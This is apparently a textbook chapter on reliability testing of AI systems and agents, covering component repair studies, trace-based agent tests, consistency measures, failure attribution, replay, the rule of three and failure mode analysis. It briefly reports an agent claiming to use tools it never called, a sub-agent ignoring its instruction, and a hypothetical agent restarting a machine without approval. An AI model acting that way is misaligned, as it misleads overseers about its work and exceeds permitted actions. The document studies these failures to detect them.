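The packing plant can fail even when every part passes its own tests. Suppose the classifier gives each tomato a ripeness score from 0 to 1, and all its scores are 0.1 too low. Ripe tomatoes were going to waste, so an engineer lowered the pass mark in the ejector's code from 0.5 to 0.4, and the line has sorted correctly since. A developer then retrains the classifier and removes the bias. The new scores are more accurate, but the line sorts worse because tomatoes with a true ripeness between 0.4 and 0.5 now pass as ripe.

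Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that fails although no part is obviously broken. The search component retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search may well have found the best match for the query, and the model may have summarised it accurately, but nothing in the system checked the procedure's date.

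### Repairing one component at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) had people stand in for better components to find out which part of a system most needs work. The system writes captions for photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, each with a score. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the picture.

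The researchers ran the system on 1,000 photographs and paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time. They fed each correction back into the system, let the later components run as usual, and had workers rate the final captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
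| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, but the reranker turned out to offer the largest gain.

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop was only seven captions in 1,000, which could be chance, but individual pictures show how a correction can do harm. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After workers removed that word, the language model produced a worse caption, about a person, because it rated a bear in glasses as unlikely.

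It is also hard to attribute a mistake to one component when several contributed to it. In another picture, the detector listed a blender that wasn't there, with a score of only 0.57. The language model used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. A better decision at any of the three stages might have kept the blender out of the caption.

How much a repair helps depends on the state of the other components. Only 80.8% of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the top ten candidates, so even a perfect reranker could not exceed that figure on its own. With all three components corrected, 86.9% of captions were satisfactory, because better word lists and sentences gave the reranker better candidates.

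The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850, probably far less than building three better components to see which one helps. But the method works only where people can read and correct what passes between components, so it can't be used on lists of activations. Human corrections are also close to the best a component could do, so real improvements to a component would usually bring smaller gains than the corrections did. Testing every combination of repaired and unrepaired components soon becomes impractical, because three components have eight combinations and ten have 1,024.

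Adding a component can also do harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

### Unit tests for the parts of an agent

The captioning system always runs its three stages in the same order. An agent's model decides at each step whether to search, call a tool or answer, so the path can change from run to run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services test how such agents reach their final answers.

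One method for testing agents combines three techniques from ordinary software testing. A trace records every operation in a turn of the conversation, such as reading from memory or calling a tool, with details such as its inputs and timing. A mock replaces the language model and returns prepared answers, so the rest of the agent receives the same answers every time. An assertion compares the trace with what the tester expects, and the test fails if they differ.

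| Part | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Memory | Write data and read it back, then try to read another user's data |
| Retrieval | Send empty and very long queries; add new data and check that a query returns it |
| Tool | Ask a weather tool about Munich and check that the values are plausible |
| Planner and memory | Restart the agent and ask a follow-up question |
| Planner and retrieval | Ask about a company policy and check that the agent retrieves the right data |
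| Planner and tools | Ask for the weather and check that the agent calls the right tool with the right city |

The retrieval test could catch the maintenance assistant's outdated procedure, provided the tester replaces a document instead of only adding one.

In one of BMW's tests, a customer gives a new phone number to an agent that helps drivers and asks it to update the record. The test passes if the trace contains a customer lookup and an update with the new number, however the agent words its reply. Testers can therefore translate the request into German or Chinese and keep the same assertions.

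Another test uses prepared answers to bring the conversation to the point where the driver asks for winter tyres. The real model then takes over, and assertions check that it looks up the available appointments and books one for the right reason.

Assertions on traces would catch failures like the one where Codex described using developer tools it had never called. Mocks, which replace the model's output with a prepared answer, can hide other failures. In the Codex bug where a sub-agent ignored its instruction and continued in its parent's role, the prepared answer would probably have followed the instruction, so the test would have passed. A test with a mock shows what the code does with a given answer, but measuring how often the real model gives that answer requires repeated runs and a pass threshold.

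Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found the causes of failed tests faster, but they give no measurements and call for a larger study.

### Fifteen models under repeated and disturbed conditions

The tests above check particular expectations about one agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how whole agents behave when a task is repeated or something around them changes. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

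Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also ran the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

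- They reworded the instructions in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- They changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.
- They injected faults into tool and API calls with a probability of 0.2.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for broken rules and harmful mistakes. The researchers calculated twelve measures from these results.

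Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task:

C = [(2p̂₁ − 1)² + (2p̂₂ − 1)² + … + (2p̂_T − 1)²] / T

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. Two agents can both succeed in 50% of all runs and have different values of C. If the first always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, every p̂ₜ is 1 or 0, so every term is 1 and C = 1. If the second succeeds half the time on every task, every term is 0 and C = 0. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it always solves, but couldn't rely on the second for any of them.

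With only five runs per task, the second agent's expected score is 0.2. It can't score exactly 0, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. Outcome consistency also rises with accuracy. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores at least (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on average, even though nobody can predict which of its runs will fail.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without injected faults:

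R = min(A_fault / A₀, 1)

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail, R is 0.90. The researchers calculated robustness to rewording and to format changes the same way.

### What the disturbances revealed

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings) improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

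Most models handled tool faults well, with robustness scores near 1 on τ-bench and high scores on GAIA. When tasks were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench leaves few valid actions to choose from, while slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead a model to start an entirely different web search.

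The paper calls it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but do poorly when instructions are reworded. However, the fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published procedure, the injector retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives a fault on only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls. A run with 20 calls has about a 35% chance of at least one such fault, whereas every reworded run started from altered instructions.

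The faults were also mostly easy to notice. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors made up 90% of them, and the rest were truncated, malformed or empty responses. None was a complete, normal-looking response with a wrong value in it, such as last year's fare. The high scores are therefore good evidence that agents can recover from an occasional error message, but little evidence of how they handle silent failures in tools.

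Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tried only one scaffold, the program around the model, for each. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and running models at temperature zero may overstate how reliable they would be in use. The study also leaves out later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

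They argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately as models become more capable, because two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

For outcome consistency, the objection applies somewhat before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score about 0.96 on consistency. But accuracy doesn't ensure robustness, because an agent could answer every question correctly while its tools work and still invent data when one times out.

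### Finding the step that went wrong

Measures like these can show that an agent is unreliable, but not which part to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, Who&When, with 184 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. For each run, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

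In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcripts and asked them to find that step. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate method, EMFA, which starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information each step took from earlier ones. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It selects up to four candidate steps from these two searches, and a language model then judges which step, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

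| Method | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Asking GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Asking Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Asking Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

The best methods find the right agent in about two thirds to four fifths of runs, but the right step in only about half of the short runs and two fifths of the long ones. The results from asking models about long runs appear to come from only 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

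Failures are hard to attribute partly because the transcripts are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records. Their best method identified the agent responsible in 66% of runs and the step where it went wrong in 30%. Without the inputs and the system description, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

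Experts don't fully agree on the right answer either. When they labelled these runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Which step gets blamed for a failure also depends on the definition of blame. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 4 and a verifier accepts it at step 6. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is at step 4, since correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame step 6, because the run was still recoverable until then. A developer might reasonably repair either agent, but a benchmark counts only one answer as correct.

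A model's activations may also contain more information about the failing step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the failing step from those activations. When asked directly, a Qwen model with seven billion weights identified the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, but a probe found it in 47.6%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so they may have learned patterns such as where the failing step usually comes.

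### Checking the blame by running the task again

Reading a transcript doesn't always show whether a suspicious step caused the failure or merely came before it. A more direct test is to change that step and run the rest again. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections of each step and counts the step as a cause if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. Where it can't re-execute the later steps, it predicts their results.

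This rule can mislead because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead compares how often the run succeeds with and without a change. It also divides credit among interacting steps using the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over all possible repair orders. If a run succeeds only when both step 3 and step 8 are repaired, each gets half the credit. The paper validates the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

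Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use repeated runs to score the models that do the diagnosing. Small models first worked through simulated office tasks for an online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. The researchers kept 62 failures that recurred when the worker tried again. These runs had 66 steps on average. A second model reads the whole run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original worker continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the worker's original action as a placebo:

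repair score = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

As a placebo, the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action, and the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time. If they had not subtracted this rate, they would have credited a useless diagnosis with those successes.

In one run, the worker had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models tested chose to rewrite the email at step 43. With seven of these rewrites, the worker succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo, a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with its original action, a score of −60 points. This repair made the system worse, as correcting the word list did in the teddy bear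 example.

Across the 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step caused the failure, but ranked eighth for repairs. Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can work without being at the original cause, because a late correction can sometimes undo an early mistake.

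Replay works only if the restored system matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that no language model could add variation. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

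The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. After the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only successes and failures would have missed the mismatch. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using an environment without randomness, and their software checks that every replayed observation matches the original exactly. A company whose agent uses live websites and a hosted model can rarely do that, and may have to compare success rates over many runs instead.

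When several parts could be at fault, *CARE* (2026), a paper on improving customer-service agents, recommends replaying the failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If that doesn't isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". This prevents developers from, for example, training a model to work around a broken tool.

The packing plant could apply the same method to an unripe tomato that passed as ripe. Either restoring the old classifier or setting the pass mark back to 0.5 would fix the result, but doing both would bring back the original problem of ripe tomatoes going to waste.

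## From component tests to a claim about failure rates

If the line correctly sorts an unripe tomato that it got wrong before, that removes one failure, but the packing plant's customers want to know how often the line will fail next season. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults, so it favours hard and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it fails.

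The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor indicator of the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents about 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

### The rule of three

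Suppose a component fails on a share p of its inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound U on its failure rate is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is almost exactly −U, so

U ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. A component whose true failure rate is above U would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test run without a failure.

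| Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the third row as an example for software that reads critical fields in financial documents. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so a tester who finds one failure in three million tests can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in a million.

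*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the rule to a program that turns plain descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering models. The program revises each model until an automatic checker finds no errors. It succeeded in all 604 test cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for the mixture of cases the paper tested. An accepted model can still describe the wrong machine, so the 0.5% covers only conformance to the language.

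Even a low failure rate makes a failure likely over many inputs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. A component that fails once in 1,000 inputs has only a 37% chance of processing the next 1,000 without a failure.

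### Where the assumptions break

The derivation assumes that the tests are independent, the component does not change, the oracle is accurate, and the test inputs are drawn from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs the system receives in use. These assumptions are all harder to satisfy with learned components.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read web pages about nine chemical substances and list the official hazard statements, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. If these were 90 independent tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3%. But ten readings of one page show little about other pages, and if each substance counts as one test, the bound is 28%. The researchers acknowledge this. They also picked the substances by hand, so even the 28% bound applies to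 other substances only if they are similar to these nine.

Failures also cluster when systems are in use. Pan and colleagues analysed California reports of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Under the usual assumption of independence, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, the trend was well within what chance could produce. Comparing companies also requires dividing the counts by miles driven. Waymo reported more events than Zoox (224 against 58) but had fewer per 1,000 miles (0.08 against 0.59).

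A count of passed tests applies only to an unchanged component, so strictly it restarts from zero after retraining or a change to the prompt or the search index. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a less drastic rule. Every test result carries the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, so a new search index cancels only the results that relied on the old one. Nobody has yet tested whether this rule leads to better decisions. It also requires a complete list of dependencies, which is hard to draw up when one part can compensate for another's bias, as the plant's ejector did for its classifier.

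The bound of 3 / n after n tests with no observed failures assumes an accurate oracle. The grader in Lee and colleagues' example accepts 30% of wrong responses, so only 70% of failures show up in the results and the bound rises to 3 / (0.7 × n), or about 4.3 / n.

**The operational profile.** Developers often choose test inputs because they are difficult, easy to collect or already labelled. Even when the test tasks match those the system will face in use, the prompts may be worded differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt shifted an older Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

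### Weighting results by use

If the test inputs come in the wrong proportions, a tester can correct for that afterwards. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany there are about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is

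4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

Both testers can reach this figure by giving each result a weight:

weight = (share of such inputs in use) / (share of such inputs in the test)

For the second tester, each cat result counts as (4/7) / 0.1 = 5.7 results and each dog result as (3/7) / 0.9 = 0.48. With these weights, the 5 wrong cats and 135 wrong dogs count as about 93 wrong outputs in 1,000, which again gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

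The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because each of the few cats now has a large effect on it. The second tester's 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for a test with the real proportions.

Weighting also lets debug tests contribute to an estimate of the failure rate. A tester can choose inputs that are likely to fail and then reduce their weight, provided the tester knows how common each kind of input is in the test and in operation.

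Several published methods apply this idea to neural networks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. They estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell and how often the classifier is wrong there, then add up the products:

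failure rate = Σᵢ (probability of cell i in use) × (error rate in cell i)

In their example, each input is a point in a square, and 62,500 cells (250 × 250) are enough. An input with ten numbers instead of two would need about 10²⁴ cells at the same resolution, and a photograph has thousands of numbers. Many cells also contain no labelled data. For those, the method uses the classifier's most common prediction as the correct label, so it would miss a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong.

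In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) start with a large collection of unlabelled inputs from actual use. They choose a small sample whose activations in the network's last hidden layer are distributed like those of the whole collection, and have people label only that sample. This method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. A simpler method, which groups inputs by the network's confidence, worked well only when the network suited the new data.

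For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weight test results by how often each type of task occurs in use. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions in one reading test correctly and 55.2% in another. If 10% of users' questions resemble the second test, the weighted average is 87.3%, and if 90% do, it is 58.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the average only from 89.4% to 84.6%. The researchers assumed these proportions for illustration. A developer has to estimate them from usage records, which may be incomplete or unavailable for privacy reasons.

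### Multiplying the rates of components

If a system works only when all its parts work, engineers say the parts are in series. When the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and each works 99% of the time and fails independently, the system works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). For the system to reach 99%, each part would need to work about 99.9% of the time.

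Shared causes of failure change this result. The system works 99% of the time if all ten parts fail on the same blurred photographs, and 90% of the time if no two ever fail together. The true figure lies between these two, so the product is close to the worst case. For a part and its backup, shared causes make the product of the failure rates too optimistic, as they did for the plant's three voting classifiers.

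Because of masking, multiplying the success rates of parts in series also underestimates the system's success rate. If each of the ten parts is wrong 1% of the time and later parts absorb half of those errors, the system's success rate is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, rather than 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Multiplying component reliabilities can also overestimate the system's reliability, because a component may do worse inside the system than in its own test. In the system, its inputs come from other components, whose outputs may be slightly off without counting as wrong. Rostamzadeh and colleagues warn that errors can compound across components in patterns that isolated tests cannot reveal. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently under the conditions in question.

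Tunctürk and colleagues estimated the failure rate of each of their three models, calculated how often a majority vote would fail if the models failed independently, and compared that with how often the vote did fail. For substances with several hazard statements, the two weaker models failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, so independent models would have failed together in about three of 70. The vote failed only once, because the two models tended to fail on different substances. With so few substances, the vote could easily have failed more often than calculated.

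Their calculation also includes the program that combines the answers. If it fails with probability v and the models outvote the right answer with probability m, the system's failure rate is

v + (1 − v) × m

Adding more models cannot bring this below v. With v set to 5%, the vote lost most of its advantage over the middle of the three models.

A company that needs a failure rate for the whole system should therefore test the whole system. The component rates are still useful for deciding which part to improve.

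### A failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers also need to know what each failure would do. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a component can fail and write down the cause, the effect, how someone would notice, and what prevents or limits the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by sorting failures into four levels:

- A technical component fails, for example by giving a wrong prediction or answering too late.
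- The operational loop fails. The agent picks the wrong tool, trusts outdated memory or retries without end, even though each output looks plausible.
- The agent's conduct exceeds what it has permission to do.
- The network or its governance fails, for example when agents lose information in handoffs or nobody is responsible for a warning.

One incident can involve several levels. The table shows how they apply to the language model in a maintenance assistant like the one that passed on an outdated procedure, assuming that it can also search documents, release machines and brief a second agent that schedules the work.

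| Level | Mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Gives a tightening value that is not in the procedure | The search returned the wrong page | A technician damages a bolt | Compare each number with the source | Withhold answers with unsupported numbers |
| Loop | Repeats a failed search | No limit on retries | The machine stands idle | Count searches per request | Call a person after three attempts |
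| Conduct | Releases a machine for restart without approval | Its account has too many permissions | The machine injures a technician | Log attempts to use restricted commands | Separate code that requires a person's approval |
| Network | Leaves a warning out of its summary | Agents exchange free text | The second agent schedules unsafe work | Compare warnings before and after the handoff | Send the original page with the summary |

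Each row suggests a fault to inject. For example, a tester can make the search return the wrong page and check that the number comparison raises an alarm. Srivastava would credit a control only after such a test shows that it works under realistic failure.

To decide which rows matter most, Srivastava splits the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × (average severity of the harm)

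Suppose the model invents a value in 1 of 200 answers, the check misses 10% of these, and each missed value causes €2,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.1 × €2,000 = €1 per answer, compared with €10 without the check. Srivastava does not put a price on harms such as injury, so the third row needs a separate judgement. Pan and colleagues add that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so average severity can be as misleading as average accuracy. The table, like hand-written tests, covers only failures that somebody thought of.

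### What standards and law require

In cars, such an analysis spans ISO/PAS 8800 for the model and ISO 26262 for the code around it. In aviation, the established software standard is DO-178C. Delseny and colleagues, whose group included engineers from Airbus and Thales, say learned parts are harder to certify because learning algorithms are statistical and because data determine a learned part's behaviour more than instructions do. The group considered only models that finish learning before they enter service, which at least keeps the deployed component the same as the tested one.

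Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but sets no maximum failure rate.

### Can testing support a rate of one in a million?

Wiesbrock argues that only statistics can show how good a learned component is, because it will always get some inputs wrong. On this view, a stricter requirement calls for more tests, drawn in the right proportions.

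Running three million tests is sometimes feasible. A program can check three million sampler outputs without human help. A person labeling one photograph every five seconds would need about 4,200 hours, or roughly two working years, to label three million. Testing agents at this scale is prohibitively expensive, since three million complex runs would cost $15 million to $45 million at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 each.

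Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests needed. If the plant were certain that its classifier fails only on striped tomatoes, which make up 2% of the crop, 60,000 tests on striped tomatoes without a failure would be enough, because 0.02 × 3 / 60,000 is one in a million. But the claim would then depend on the plant being right that the classifier never fails on the other 98%.

The objection to claiming very low failure rates is that, beyond some point, mistakes in the assumptions matter more than the number of tests. Suppose one tomato in 100,000 has a disease that the test photographs don't include, and the classifier always gets it wrong. The classifier's failure rate is then at least ten in a million, even if it passed three million tests. To rule this out, the plant would have to know its operational profile to within about one part in a million.

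*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this objection. It describes networks that should always output 0 but don't, and for which the number of random tests needed to find a wrong output grows exponentially with input size. A method that inspects the weights can reject these networks in constant time. However, failures this rare in random tests are equally rare in use if real inputs follow the same distribution. They become dangerous when the cases that the tests almost never reach occur more often in real use.

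Components can fail in many ways, and testing may not reveal them all. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. In a simplified version of their method with a 10% threshold, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that each session will reveal no new kind of failure. The money is multiplied by 1.1 if the session reveals none and by 0.1 if it reveals one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Once it reaches 20, the tester can stop and take 10% as the upper bound.

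That takes 32 clean sessions in a row, three more than the rule of three requires, but the tester may check after every session. The full method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10% on recorded sessions of coding agents, where the researchers distinguished 538 kinds of failure.

For most learned components, testing can realistically support a claim of about one failure in a thousand inputs, or one in ten thousand where labels are cheap. One in a million is plausible for parts that a program can check and whose inputs are well understood, such as samplers and numerical kernels. The usual target for catastrophic failures of large aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Such a system can include a learned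 component only if something simpler and verifiable keeps that component's failures from becoming catastrophic, as in the simplex architecture.
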